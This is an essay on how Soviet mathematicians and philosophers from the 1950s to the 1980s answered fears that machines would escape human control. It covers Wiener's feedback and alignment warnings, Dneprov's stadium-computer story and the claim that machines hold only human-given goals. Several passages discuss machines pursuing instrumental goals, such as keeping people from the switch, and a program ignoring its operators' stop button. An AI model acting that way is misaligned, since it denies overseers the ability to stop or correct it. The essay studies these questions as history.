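# How Soviet cyberneticists answered the fear that machines would escape human control

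## The fears put to Soviet cyberneticists and the setting in which they answered

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave it that name in a 1948 book. The Soviet press at first denounced it, but from the late 1950s the state gave it councils, institutes and university departments. It remained a single field there long after Western researchers had divided it among computer science, robotics and management. Readers and lecture audiences soon began asking the mathematicians, engineers and philosophers who took it up whether intelligent machines could escape human control and turn against people, and they were still answering that question in the 1980s. Some denied that a machine could think at all, while others expected machines to overtake people and were not worried.

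### A governor and its circuit

Feedback means using information about the result of an action to correct the next action. James Watt's governor for the steam engine is a simple example. The engine turns an upright shaft, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the balls sink and the valve opens. The position of the balls indicates the engine's speed.

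The mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Alexei Lyapunov and the military computer specialist Anatoly Kitov explained this scheme to Soviet readers in a 1955 article, which Flores (2022) published in English translation in *Soviet Cybernetics*. They divided any automatic system into a controlled object (the engine) and a controller (the balls and linkage). The controller sends control signals to the object and receives feedback signals from it. In the simplest case the controller responds in proportion to the error. If *x* is the actual speed and *x\** the desired one, the error is *e = x − x\**, and the valve moves by *u = −ke*, where *k* is a positive constant. Very little energy passes through the controller compared with the energy it directs. They found the same circuit in an animal moving a limb, where the brain sends impulses to the muscles and the senses send back signals about the limb's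 position.

The desired speed is the governor's goal, the result its action tends towards. An engineer set it when he chose the weights and arms, and the governor cannot change it. Much of the dispute over rebellious machines is about whether this is still true when the controller is a computer that learns.

### From "pseudoscience" to an Academy council

Wiener applied the same scheme to engines, brains and societies, but the Soviet Union already had an official theory of brains and societies. Dialectical materialism, the philosophy that the Communist Party taught, held that life, thought and society grow out of matter but have their own laws, which cannot be derived from mechanics. Anyone who described a nervous system or a ministry as a control circuit was therefore using terms coined by an American to discuss subjects on which Party philosophers claimed authority.

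Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, traces the trouble over cybernetics to two orders that Soviet scientists received at the same time, to "overtake and surpass" Western science, above all in weapons, and to "criticize and destroy" it for its ideological faults. Both applied to cybernetics. From 1950 journalists, philosophers and psychologists attacked it in newspapers and academic journals, with charges that followed those of the wider campaign against Western science. They called it mechanistic for reducing living and social processes to mechanical ones, and idealistic for treating information as something non-material. They also called it reactionary for aiming to replace class-conscious workers with obedient machines, and imperialistic for helping to build remotely controlled weapons. In 1953 a writer signing as "Materialist" asked in *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions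 of Philosophy) whom cybernetics served. In 1954 an entry in the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* described it as a "reactionary pseudoscience".

The critics praised the computer as a technical achievement, fit for calculation and automation, and objected only to comparing computers with living or social things. Gerovitch argues that Soviet computer designers accepted these terms, dropping the philosophy and using the machines almost entirely for work on nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defence. This meant giving up the idea of the "thinking machine", the period's phrase for a computer or automaton that does what counts as thought in people.

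Historians disagree on how far this amounted to a persecution. Krushanov (2021), in *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR*, thinks that Soviet philosophers have nothing to apologise for. He argues that the Party apparatus, caught in a power struggle after Stalin died in 1953, could not have launched a national campaign, and he suspects that the "Materialist" article was a new editor's way of making his mark. He also repeats an unnamed informant's report that the dictionary entry was written by a deputy of Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet stored-program computer. The historian who first printed that report did not vouch for it, and the argument about 1953 does not apply to the attacks of the preceding years. It seems safe to say that work on computers never stopped, and that Wiener's book was meanwhile kept in closed library collections.

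Kitov read it in one of them in 1951, at a design bureau that was building an early Soviet computer. According to a biographical sketch by Yury Revich, which Flores published in English with the 1955 article, Kitov and Lyapunov lectured on cybernetics at leading research institutes for two years from mid-1953 and brought in Sobolev, a full member of the Academy of Sciences, to lend the article weight. The article appeared in issue 4 of *Voprosy filosofii* for 1955, the journal that had printed "Materialist". The same issue carried the Marxist philosopher Ernst Kolman's essay "What is cybernetics?", and Kolman (1956), *Co je to kybernetika*, offered it to Czech readers the next year. The political thaw after the 1956 Party congress and the armed forces' interest both helped. By 1959 a Soviet publisher had issued Wiener's book in Russian. That year the Academy set up a Scientific Council on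 Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral. The council's book series, which began in 1961, was called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*.

Kitov fared badly after the victory. In January 1959 he wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Party leader, to propose a network of computer centres that would manage the economy in peacetime and serve the army in war. He wrote again that autumn, enclosing a plan of some 200 pages that opened with criticism of the Ministry of Defence. The Party leadership passed the plan to the ministry for review, and Kitov soon lost his Party membership and his post as head of the ministry's computing centre. Revich blames both Kitov's lack of tact and resistance from officials who would have lost power to an objective system of accounts. Soviet writers could now say in print that a machine might control a great deal, but it was still risky to ask what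 it would control inside the Soviet state.

### Superfluous people, literal orders, machines with aims

The question "Will machines turn against us?" covers three fears that people often treat as one. Krushanov does this when he describes how Wiener's early readers feared losing their jobs and being enslaved by clever machines.

The most down-to-earth of these fears is that machines will make people superfluous. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener expected an abrupt and final end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer conjecture. This fear grows with every machine that works well, even if no machine goes wrong.

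Another fear was that a machine would obey its instructions literally when they left out something everyone took for granted. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The fear that novelists describe is domination, in which a machine acquires aims of its own and people either stand in the way of those aims or become instruments of them. Wiener took this fear from Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Soviet readers could find it in "The Friend", a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about a machine that wants to control humanity. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of modern probability theory, praised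 the story's wit in an essay near the front of Berg, Kolman and Pekelis (1968), *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*. He wrote that people most often asked him whether machines could reproduce themselves and improve as they did so, whether they could be glad, sad or dissatisfied, and whether they could set themselves problems that their constructors had not given them. The last question is the most closely related to domination, since a machine that sets its own problems may set itself some that nobody wanted it to solve.

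The bottle factory example shows how the three fears differ. If the machine runs the factory perfectly, the workers lose their jobs. If it follows its instructions to the letter, the owner loses his money. Butler's prophecy would be fulfilled only if the machine came to want bottles or power for itself and therefore kept the owner from switching it off. An argument can answer one of these fears without answering the others. Proving that machines have no will does not address the owner's bankruptcy, and a state that finds new work for every dismissed worker still has programs that follow instructions literally. People lose control of a machine when they can no longer correct or stop it from doing things they do not want, and this can happen through literal obedience as well as through rebellion.

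### What Wiener warned against

Wiener began his 1960 article, which came from a lecture of the previous December, by attacking the popular reassurance that machines must always remain subject to people because nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. His counter-example was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. In outline, such a program gives each legal move a score, for instance *S = aC + bM + cN*, where *C* is command of the board, *M* is mobility and *N* is the number of pieces, and plays the move with the highest score. From time to time it stops playing, reviews the record of past games and changes the weights *a*, *b* and *c* so that positions common in won games score higher. By Wiener's account, the program could beat Samuel after ten to twenty hours of this training.

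The example shows less than Wiener's phrase about machines that escape their maker's "completely effective control" might suggest. Wiener reported in *God and Golem, Inc.* that Samuel was no checkers expert and could win again with some further instruction. More importantly, the program changed how it played but not its aim, which was still to win at checkers by the rules. In the terms of the steam governor, it had changed *k* but not *x\**. But the example does refute the popular consolation as it stands, because the programmer could not foresee the moves that would beat him.

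Wiener's argument about speed is the better one, and it does not depend on Samuel's program. He granted that people can in principle come to understand any machine they build, but denied that they will do so in time. People steer by feedback, so being able to switch a machine off is useless to someone who has not yet learned that he should. Wiener compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand because his muscles, though sound, send back no signals about the body's position. When a machine acts on its data faster than people can follow, its operators are in the same condition, and their criticism, even if correct, may come long after the damage.

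This delay is dangerous because the machine carries out its instructions literally. Wiener drew on folk tales and on W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He wrote in the 1964 book that magic of this kind "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The military version frightened him most. A learning machine that is to decide when to launch a nuclear attack cannot train on real nuclear wars, so it must train on war games. If its programmers define victory by the points of the game and forget to include their own country's survival, it may win on points in a war that destroys the country. His rule was that, where people cannot intervene quickly, they had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is now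 known as the problem of alignment, making a system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend.

*God and Golem, Inc.* also considers the remedies engineers were likely to offer. One was the fail-safe device, which makes a breakdown harmless, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting. Wiener thought such devices useful against dangers already recognised but of very little value against others. He preferred to keep a person in the loop, and wrote that he would not care to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle by which he could take over. He held that "gadget worshipers", people who admire machines because they never answer back and can be blamed for decisions, exist under both free enterprise and communism. He believed that both the United States and Russia might be toying with learning machines for the nuclear button, though he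 offered no evidence, saying only that he knew of nothing to contradict it.

Wiener had much less evidence that machines would come to dominate people. His main argument was an analogy with slavery. Masters want slaves who are both clever and submissive, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", so he argued that Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines rise to a higher psychological level. Yet the Greek philosopher in the analogy, who outwits his Roman owner, had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any. Soviet critics directed much of their criticism at this gap, and Wiener's argument gave them more detail to criticize than Butler's or Lem's did. Wiener visited Moscow in 1960, and Kolman, in answering him, blamed capitalism for the danger.

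### The people who answered

Berg, a radio engineer by career, was the organiser. As head of the Academy's council, he wrote and edited much of what the public read about cybernetics. Kolman, born in Prague, had trained in mathematics but spent most of his life as a Marxist philosopher, and he wanted to save cybernetics from both its enemies and its enthusiasts. Kolmogorov ran a laboratory of probability and statistical methods at Moscow University. Sobolev had directed the calculations for Soviet nuclear weapons as a deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, and used that position to find money and parts for new computers. Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, another mathematician, directed the Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow.

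Two others worked in Kiev. Viktor Glushkov headed the Institute of Cybernetics and planned OGAS, a nationwide computer network for managing the Soviet economy that was never built as he designed it. Nikolai Amosov, a heart surgeon, proposed computer models of everything "of the living type", from the cell to society, in *Моделирование сложных систем* (Modelling Complex Systems, 1968). Evald Ilyenkov, a Marxist philosopher in Moscow, differed most from all the others and regarded talk of thinking machines as a misunderstanding of what thought is.

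Most of these men had reasons to speak well of computers. Several owed their institutes to the promise of cybernetics, and Sobolev and Berg had close ties to defence. These interests probably influenced which worries they dwelt on, though they are not evidence against what the men said.

### Two collections and how to read them

Much of the argument reached the public through two books. Berg and Kolman edited *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*, which the Academy's press published in 1963. The publisher Nauka brought out *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* in 1968, with the science journalist Viktor Pekelis as a third editor. Both books were for general readers and contain Kolmogorov's essay "Automata and Life". Kolmogorov first presented it as a talk to a seminar at Moscow University, then reworked some of its theses for the popular magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi*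 (Technology for Youth).

The 1968 volume has 311 pages in three chapters: the argument over whether an automaton can be a thinking being, a survey of opinions about cybernetics, and more speculative subjects such as cyborgs and life alongside robots. The editors included novelists and foreigners. Lem wrote on the myths of science, the science-fiction writer Sever Gansovsky wrote on the machine as a personality, and the French cyberneticists Albert Ducrocq and Louis Couffignal also appear.

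Soviet censors cleared every book before it went to press, and authors and editors knew what would pass. In their foreword, Berg and his co-editors rely on Marx and Lenin, insist that every machine works to a purpose which people have put into it, and entrust the problem of thinking machines to an alliance of the sciences with dialectical materialism. A few pages later Kolmogorov calls Engels's definition of life "progressive and correct" for its time, then sets it aside in favour of a wider one that would admit artificial beings. Because quoting Lenin was safe, a quotation from him in such a book is weaker evidence of what its author believed than a departure from the official line. Silence is the hardest thing to interpret, above all on military computing. The machines that did most of the country's early calculations served weapons programmes that no popular book could discuss, and Kitov's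 network plan was itself secret. Soviet authors could write freely about the Pentagon's automatic weapons but not about their own side's.

Readers without Russian usually read the 1968 book in a translation that the US Army's Foreign Science and Technology Center issued in 1970. According to the Army's notice, the translation received a "minimum of copy editing". It also omits several articles that another US government service, the Joint Publications Research Service, had translated separately, so the Army volume alone gives a lopsided picture of the book. The translators rendered French names phonetically from the Cyrillic, so Ducrocq appears as "Dyukrok".

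Some of the errors affect the argument. In the first thesis of "Automata and Life", the Army text has Kolmogorov say that space travel may bring us into contact with "forms of living matter" that have the properties of living and thinking beings but a different structure. Kolmogorov's letter to Berg, *Письмо А. И. Бергу*, gives the wording he prepared for the magazine, which is *формы движения материи*, "forms of motion of matter". This standard term of Soviet Marxism leaves open whether the things in question are alive, which the thesis goes on to discuss. Kolmogorov also told Berg that he had thought through and edited his theses with care. The body of the essay, however, is a popular account by his colleague M. G. Rychkova, and he warned readers that some of its phrasing, and so some of its shades of meaning, were hers. Even in Russian, the numbered theses are therefore a more reliable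 guide to his views on fine points than the pages after them.

Elsewhere the translation loses a negative. The English foreword criticises anyone who "does acknowledge" the essential difference between the living and the non-living, and in the same sentence condemns those who separate the two completely, so the sense requires "does not acknowledge". Kolmogorov appears to say that we are defenceless against solipsism, the doctrine that one can be sure only of one's own mind, if we accept that will and emotion could be given a strict scientific definition. He must have meant that we are defenceless if we reject it. In a third passage, the editors remark that nobody can yet prove an artificial thinking being to be possible, and then, in the English, that "such problems are still impossible". This could mean that such a being cannot be made, or that the question cannot yet be put so categorically.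 The next sentence quotes Marx on how mankind sets itself only the problems that it can solve, which favours the second reading, but only the Russian text could settle it.

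## The reply that a machine cannot think and so cannot rebel

Whatever the garbled English sentence about artificial thinking beings meant in Russian, one of the three editors had made his own view plain six years earlier. Berg wrote in 1962 that machines do not think and never will, and that only living nerve cells, combined in a human brain, can do so. The commentary on *Письмо А. И. Бергу* sets his words against those of Kolmogorov, who was ready to call a system "thinking" if one could sensibly discuss science or literature with it. Anyone who feared rebellious machines could draw comfort from Berg's denial by way of four premises:

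1. To rebel is to act on a will of one's own against those who give the orders.
2. Only a being that thinks has a will.
3. Thought arises only in social and working life.
4. A machine has no social or working life.

It follows that no machine thinks, has a will, or can rebel. The inference is valid, so a critic must either reject a premise or show that the conclusion is less reassuring than worried readers hoped. Defenders of this reply mostly argued for the claim about where thought comes from. They tended to take the claims about will for granted and to leave readers to infer that machines could not rebel.

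### Creation, calculation and social life

The historian Olessia Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), finds that Soviet authors repeated two arguments against thinking machines in philosophical, scientific and popular writing. The first was that creation differs from calculation, so a computer can only reproduce existing patterns. The second was that human thinking is social in origin, the product of countless generations acting together and not of brain chemistry. Many enthusiasts for cybernetics, not only Party philosophers, refused to say that computers think. Kirtchik suspects common roots in older Russian scholarship. Before the war, for example, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky had described child development as essentially social, and his theory still dominated Soviet psychology in the 1960s and 1970s.

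Berg and colleagues recall a French physiologist who declared in 1955 that a machine could not learn, pass from the concrete to the abstract or exercise criticism. By 1968 they considered most of his assertions groundless. Other sceptics pointed to a mathematical limit. Some classes of problem have no algorithm, meaning no general procedure that settles every case in a finite number of steps, so no computer program can settle every case. In *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (On the Discussion of the Prospects of Cybernetics), a contemporary account of the Moscow dispute, the Czech philosopher Ladislav Tondl (1963) answered that people cannot do so either, and that a machine can imitate the approximation or trial and error they use instead. Tondl also rejected the argument that nobody could model the brain because it has infinitely many properties. He wrote that every material thing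 is inexhaustible in that sense, but that the brain's possible responses to given situations are finite in number.

The engineers Ivan Artobolevsky and A. E. Kobrinsky raised a more careful objection to Kolmogorov's lecture of April 1961. They granted that automata would solve more and more mental problems, but expected them to do it in a way quite unlike human thinking, and thought the difference would grow as people learned more about themselves. Tondl gave parallels from the history of technology. A stone hammer imitated a clenched fist, while a steam hammer looks nothing like one, and the newest jets resemble birds less than the first aeroplanes did. Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky may well have been right, but this should not reassure anyone worried about control. A machine can reach good results by a method unlike ours, just as a jet outflies a bird, and its operators will then find it harder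 to foresee what it does next, which was Wiener's complaint about the checkers program.

The 1968 foreword briefly sets out the argument that thought has a social origin. People exchange information as they work together, the exchange gives rise to languages and other systems of symbols, and thought and consciousness develop along with them. Evidence about children or early humans could count for or against this historical account. But the editors also write that "intelligence" applies only to social objects and has no meaning outside society, which is a rule for using the word. They treat "machine" in the same way. If a future science grew artificial organisms with some mental life, they see hardly any basis for calling the results machines. These definitions keep "a machine cannot think" true whatever engineers build, so the claim does not reassure a person who fears an artificial being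 with a will of its own, whatever it is called. A few pages later, Kolmogorov objects to people who settle such questions by defining a machine as a mere artificial creation of man, and in the English version he calls the manoeuvre "hardly intelligent".

Berg's sentence of 1962 also fits awkwardly with the social account. If only living nerve cells can think, even a computer that had worked among people for decades could not, but the social account gives a much less clear reason for excluding that computer. A Marxist could say that it takes part in work only as an instrument of labour and never as a worker, but would then have to explain what would turn an instrument into a worker. One could also say that thought requires both nerve cells and society, but then the nerve-cell requirement is what excludes the computer, and Berg's sentence gives no argument for it. The semiotician Yury Lotman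 agreed that intelligence is social but drew a different lesson in 1977. Kirtchik reports that he wanted a theory of artificial intelligence to start from culture, the collective consciousness, and not from the individual mind.

### Fourteen hundred mathematicians in a stadium

The best-known Soviet illustration of the denial that machines can think is Anatoly Dneprov's short story *The Game* (1961). Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich, a physicist and former military intelligence officer who worked for a time at *Tekhnika – molodezhi*, the magazine that printed Kolmogorov's theses. In the story, 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians agree to play what Professor Zarubin calls a purely mathematical game.

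On a Sunday morning the players sit on the grass of the Lenin Stadium in rectangles marked with orange lines. Each team and each player has a binary number. Zarubin explains the rules three times, then gives binary numbers to a player by the northern stand, who passes each one to a neighbour chosen by its first digits. The others add their personal numbers to whatever they receive and use the result to pick the next neighbour. The narrator, who sits between two teams, passes on only the first four digits of each number, and by the third hour he has done this at least seventy times. An organiser writes down what the player at one corner tells him. Shortly before the end a student from Saratov, dizzy and bored, walks out. With nobody to take his next number, the narrator gives it to the young man who was sitting on her left.

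The next day Zarubin asks the delegates whether they know what they were doing, and they do not. He asks who speaks Portuguese, and the hall bursts out laughing. He then reads out a Portuguese sentence and the translation the stadium produced: "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and he infers that somebody left early. The delegates had been simulating the Ural, a Soviet production computer. The Georgian delegation served as its memory and held the program, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar, and the Russians held the dictionary.

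Professor Zarubin asks whether machines can think, and the audience roars "No!" Only Anton Golovin, the narrator's roommate and a cybernetics enthusiast, objects. He says nobody claims that a single neuron has thoughts, since a thought is the joint product of many. Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the thinking players could grasp, and Golovin sits down. Zarubin concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking, and that thinking is a higher form of the motion of living matter.

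Kirtchik compares the story with the "Chinese room" of 1980, in which the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself handling Chinese characters by rule without knowing the language. Dneprov's version shows that people can carry out every step of a translation without any of them understanding the sentence, so a good translation does not prove that the parts of the translator understand it. Zarubin also concludes that the whole did not understand it, but Golovin has the better argument here, since a person can understand Portuguese although none of their nerve cells does. Zarubin answers him with a joke and a definition, but the definition hardly fits, because every part of this machine was alive.

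He also cites the British mathematician Alan Turing for the idea that one must become a machine to find out whether it thinks. Turing presented this in 1950 as the extreme that a consistent sceptic would reach, and he preferred the polite convention that everyone thinks. Golovin invokes that convention earlier in the story. In any case, the delegates had not become the machine, because each had acted as only one switch in it.

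Dneprov's argument has no bearing on whether machines are dangerous. Tondl noticed that people who ask whether a machine can think may mean the final result of the process, or may also mean the process itself and the material that carries it. Dneprov grants the result and denies the rest, but machines hurt people through their results. Suppose the Portuguese text had been an order to open a sluice, and the player at the corner had worked a motor instead of talking to a man with a notebook. The sluice would have opened and the water would have reached anyone downstream, even though none of the 1,400 mathematicians understood the order. Their ignorance would also have removed a safeguard, since a clerk who understood the order could have questioned it.

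The spoiled word illustrates the point without changing the plot. The narrator saw that a player was missing and improvised a way around the gap, but he could not tell how this would affect the sentence. Zarubin recognized the error because he knew how the sentence should end, and he told the players about it a day later.

Dneprov himself wrote a story in which a brilliant robot goes after her creator with a scalpel to study his nervous system. It appeared in English in *More Soviet Science Fiction*, an anthology by Yefremov, Dnieprov and colleagues. According to the note that accompanies the English text of "The Game", Dneprov's usual theme was the harm that great discoveries do in the hands of bad or irresponsible people.

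### Ilyenkov's relation between people

Ilyenkov made a similar argument in philosophical terms in "Machine and Man: Cybernetics and Philosophy", which he published with Aleksandr Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov in a 1966 collective volume on Lenin's theory of reflection. Kirtchik, who translates a passage from it, ranks it among the most insightful critiques of machine intelligence from the standpoint of dialectical materialism. They argued that intelligence comes from the social and material activity of generations, and that machines are part of what this activity has left behind, the "material body of civilization". In their view, Western engineers and mathematicians became entangled in the problem of "man and machine" because they did not know how to formulate it. The problem actually concerns "the relationship between man and man", because people deal with one another through machines. For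 example, a weaver who loses his job to an automatic loom has a dispute with whoever installed it, although he sees only the loom.

Ilyenkov's position is stronger than Zarubin's because it does not depend on machines being harmless. He could admit any amount of damage and blame people for it. The fear of domination then looks like a mistake about who is dominating whom, and that explanation is plausible for much of what Butler and the novelists described.

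This reply works less well for Wiener's bottle manufacturer, who ruins himself with his own machine. The only other possible party to the conflict is the programmer, who did not want the unsold bottles either. Ilyenkov treats the machine as something that stands between people and mediates their relations. Dneprov's stadium also stood between people, Zarubin and his audience, and it produced a word that neither had chosen.

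Ilyenkov returned to the subject in "The Mystery of the Black Box", a parody subtitled "science-fiction prelude", in his 1968 book *On Idols and Ideals*. In engineering, a black box is a device known only by its inputs and outputs. According to Kirtchik's summary, Ilyenkov argued that computers and human thought are incompatible because computers follow a binary logic free of internal contradiction, whereas human thought is dialectical, meaning that contradictions drive it forward. She names Kolmogorov as a particular target. Kolmogorov had protested that nobody should hide behind the claim that there is no dialectic in the machine, though he called himself a great sceptic in practice.

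The argument has a gap, because switches that work consistently can still be used to express inconsistent things. Each player in the stadium did consistent arithmetic, but together they produced nonsense. Similarly, a computer can store a statement and its denial without any contradiction in its circuits. Ilyenkov could reply that storing a contradiction is not the same as feeling compelled to resolve it, and that only someone who lives among other people feels that compulsion. He may be right, but the argument then depends on social life again, and the contrast between binary and dialectical logic adds little.

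### Pospelov's chess players

The denial that machines could think persisted while the Academy was setting up institutions for artificial intelligence. Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general and specialist in automatic control, led that effort. In 1986 he told the Academy's members that artificial intelligence, in the literal sense, did not exist and never would. In the same address he asked them to found a council on artificial intelligence, and they did.

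He explained his reasoning in a book on planning methods that he published with two co-authors in 1985. He wrote that a computer can produce the same results as human creative work because people have put their knowledge and intellect into it, and that the machine has no intellect of its own. In his view, a chess tournament with a computer is therefore "a tournament between programmers who have invested their art in writing chess programs".

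Pospelov is right about the credit and the blame. The computer has nothing to gain from winning, and if its program cheats, the complaint should go to a person. His remark is less convincing as a description of the play. It implies that Samuel lost to himself when his checkers program beat him. Samuel did put his skill into the program, but he could not have found its moves himself while playing, and he had not chosen the final weights that produced them. A programmer can write a program and still be unable to predict what it will do next.

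### From "cannot think" to "cannot threaten"

The inference from "no machine can rebel" to "no machine can endanger us" assumes that only rebellion is dangerous. Watt's governor refutes this. Nobody supposes that it thinks, and every part of it moves exactly as its construction makes it move. But if a fitter connects the linkage the wrong way round, the valve moves by *u = +ke* instead of *u = −ke*. A slight excess of speed then opens the valve, the engine runs faster, the error grows and the valve opens further, until it is fully open or something breaks.

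People can lose control of a machine that does not think, even if a defender might call this case an ordinary accident that the operators can end by shutting off the steam. A furnace's program might keep the door locked and ignore the stop button until the heating cycle ends, because its author was worried about burns. If a cooling pipe bursts halfway through, the operators see what is happening and want to stop it but cannot, while the program runs just as its author wrote it.

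The argument therefore depends on what "rebel" means. If rebellion requires a will in the full human sense, the four premises may all be true, and they rule out machines with grudges and ambitions. That is useful to a reader of Lem or Butler, but it does not help the owner of the furnace. If "rebel" covers any case in which a machine acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it, rebellion needs no will, so the first premise is false and the inference fails. Defining "will" more loosely, as steering persistently towards a result despite disturbances, does not save the argument either, because the governor does that without thinking.

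Pospelov maintained that the computer had no intellect of its own while he was developing a computer network to coordinate the country's planning and management bodies. He did not take this lack of intellect as a reason to give computers less to control, although it could have been one, because a controller that understands nothing cannot notice that an order has become absurd.

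## The reply that a machine has only the goals people give it

Another Soviet reply, which could reassure even people who expected machines to think one day, was that a machine has only the goals people give it. Pospelov used this reply when he called a computer chess tournament a contest between programmers. Kolmogorov had given it its most authoritative wording in his 1958 article "Cybernetics" for the *Great Soviet Encyclopaedia*, which ends by stating that all machines, including the most complex, carry out only auxiliary operations for purposes that people have set. In the United States, Arthur Samuel defended a similar view, objecting to how Wiener had used Samuel's checkers program.

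The claim that a machine has only the goals people give it does not depend on a theory of thought. If this is true, a machine cannot come to want power over people unless somebody gave it that goal, and anyone who worries about machines should worry about their owners instead. Whether this follows depends on what it means to give a machine a goal.

### From the encyclopaedia to self-reproducing machines

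In his essay for the 1968 collection by Berg and colleagues, Kolman quoted the encyclopaedia sentence against its author, who had since been asking whether machines might pose problems for themselves. Kolman thought the sentence was as valid as ever and knew of nothing that contradicted it. He mentioned machines that worked out their own programs and others that produced scientific hypotheses, but argued that they did so only because people had programmed them to. He thought machines able to reproduce and improve themselves would also owe these abilities to their designer "in the final analysis".

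In their foreword, the three editors write "with complete conviction" that cybernetic devices replace human labour only because people built them to a specific design and put a specific purpose into their programs. They hold that this remains true when a machine compiles its own program, responds to random changes in its surroundings, corrects its own faults, or finds a shorter method after solving a number of related problems. They say the same of a machine that refuses to solve a wrongly formulated problem, and even of the "almost fantastic case" of machines that reproduce themselves or build better versions.

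The list is odd support for the claim, because in nearly every case the designer knows less than usual about what the machine will do. A programmer who lets the machine compile its own program knows how it compiles programs but not what steps the program will contain, and one who lets it build successors may not know even how the successors compile theirs.

The machine that refuses a problem also makes it unclear who counts as "man". Suppose a programmer has included a check that stops the machine whenever someone asks it to divide by zero. If the operator orders such a division, the machine does not carry it out, and the programmer's purpose prevails over the operator's. This is sensible for division by zero, but the furnace that kept its door locked while a cooling pipe burst worked on the same principle. A machine may therefore have only goals that people gave it and still act against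 the wishes of everyone present, if the people who set those goals are elsewhere.

### Cause, choice and foresight

The claim that a machine has only the goals people give it may mean only that people cause those goals. Without a builder and a programmer, there would be no machine and so no goals. In this sense the claim is true of anything people make, including a governor with its linkage installed backwards. It may also mean that people choose the goals, so that somebody wanted and specified every result a machine pursues. Or it may mean that people foresee what pursuing a goal will involve, including the means the machine will use and the side effects.

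The editors' example of the shorter method shows how these meanings differ. The arithmetic comes from Sobolev and Lyapunov's *Kybernetika a přírodověda* (Cybernetics and Natural Science, 1959), a Czech translation of their 1958 article in *Voprosy filosofii*. To explain what an algorithm is, they describe how a machine raises a number *a* to the power 2⁷, or 128. The machine squares *a* and keeps squaring the result, producing *a²*, *a⁴*, *a⁸*, *a¹⁶*, *a³²*, *a⁶⁴* and *a¹²⁸*. It counts the squarings and stops after the seventh.

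Now suppose that a programmer who wants *a¹²⁸* does not think of repeated squaring and tells a machine to multiply by *a* again and again, which takes 127 multiplications. He also lets the machine look for ways to save steps, and it finds the squaring method, which takes seven. People caused the goal, and the programmer chose it, since he wanted *a¹²⁸* and got it. He did not foresee the squarings, but that does no harm as long as the final number is all that anybody needs.

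But suppose a colleague had been filling in a table with the intermediate powers, such as *a³* and *a⁵*, that the slow method left in the machine's memory. The slow method produced 127 powers and the fast one produces seven, so 120 are missing. Nobody had told the machine to keep them, because nobody had ever needed to. The machine has ruined the colleague's table while pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

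Neither the claim that people cause a machine's goals nor the claim that they choose them answers the fear of literal obedience. Wiener's manufacturer chose maximum output, and the father in the story of the monkey's paw chose £200. The claim about choice doesn't fully answer the fear of domination either. Hardly anybody would choose to be ruled by a machine, but a machine can pursue goals that nobody chose. The machine in the example computed *a⁶⁴*, which nobody had asked for, because it was a step towards *a¹²⁸*. A goal pursued because it helps to reach another is called an instrumental goal. If keeping people away from the switch were a step towards a goal that a person had chosen, having chosen that goal would not prevent it.

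A well-meaning person who could foresee what a task would involve could decide not to start it. A defender of the reply could answer that people need no foresight if they can stop the machine in time. That may be so, but then safety depends on somebody watching the machine and being able to switch it off, and Wiener had already explained why the watcher might be too late. Kolman and his fellow editors argue that machines act as they do "only because" people designed them so, and that self-programming is itself a programmed ability. These arguments trace a machine's powers back to the people who gave it them. The editors do not argue that designers will foresee what their machines do, or that operators will always be able to stop them.

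### The claim in Soviet writing from 1958 to 1961

The claim was already common by the time the collection appeared. Berg (1960), in *O některých problémech kybernetiky* (On Some Problems of Cybernetics), includes it in his account of control, in which a controller issues commands "in accordance with" goals and tasks already determined. He writes that mechanisms and automata serve people, not the other way around. He thought some sociologists and economists undervalued this fact when they judged the effects of automation.

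Berg also came closer than the 1968 foreword to saying what would make the claim reassuring. He put people first among the conditions of technical progress, ahead of the organisation of work, production methods, mechanisation, energy supply and, last, automation. In his view, new equipment is useful only when the people in charge of it are qualified and know what it can do. A programmed lathe works better the more logical and competent its orders are. Berg was asking for something like foresight, but from factories that were short of trained staff. His argument gives no reason to expect the same foresight when a machine compiles its own orders.

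Berg's article also includes a goal that no person set. He counts living organisms among the systems that cybernetics studies, and describes physiological processes whose goal is to preserve the organism while its surroundings change. He did not ask whether a machine could ever have a goal that people had not given it.

Sobolev and Lyapunov had gone into more detail about machines that find their own way to a goal. Their example was the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built to reach a stable state under outside disturbance. If it cannot become stable with its controls connected one way, it reconnects them at random and tries again, and in most cases it eventually succeeds.

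The steam engine with the misconnected governor shows why this is useful. Suppose the valve moves by *u = ce*, where *e* is the error in speed and the machine can change *c*. When the error passes some limit, the machine draws new values of *c* at random until it finds one that makes the error die away. The designer fixed the desired speed *x\** but not *c*. Sobolev and Lyapunov conclude that such a machine can find a way of working that its designer neither foresaw nor knew.

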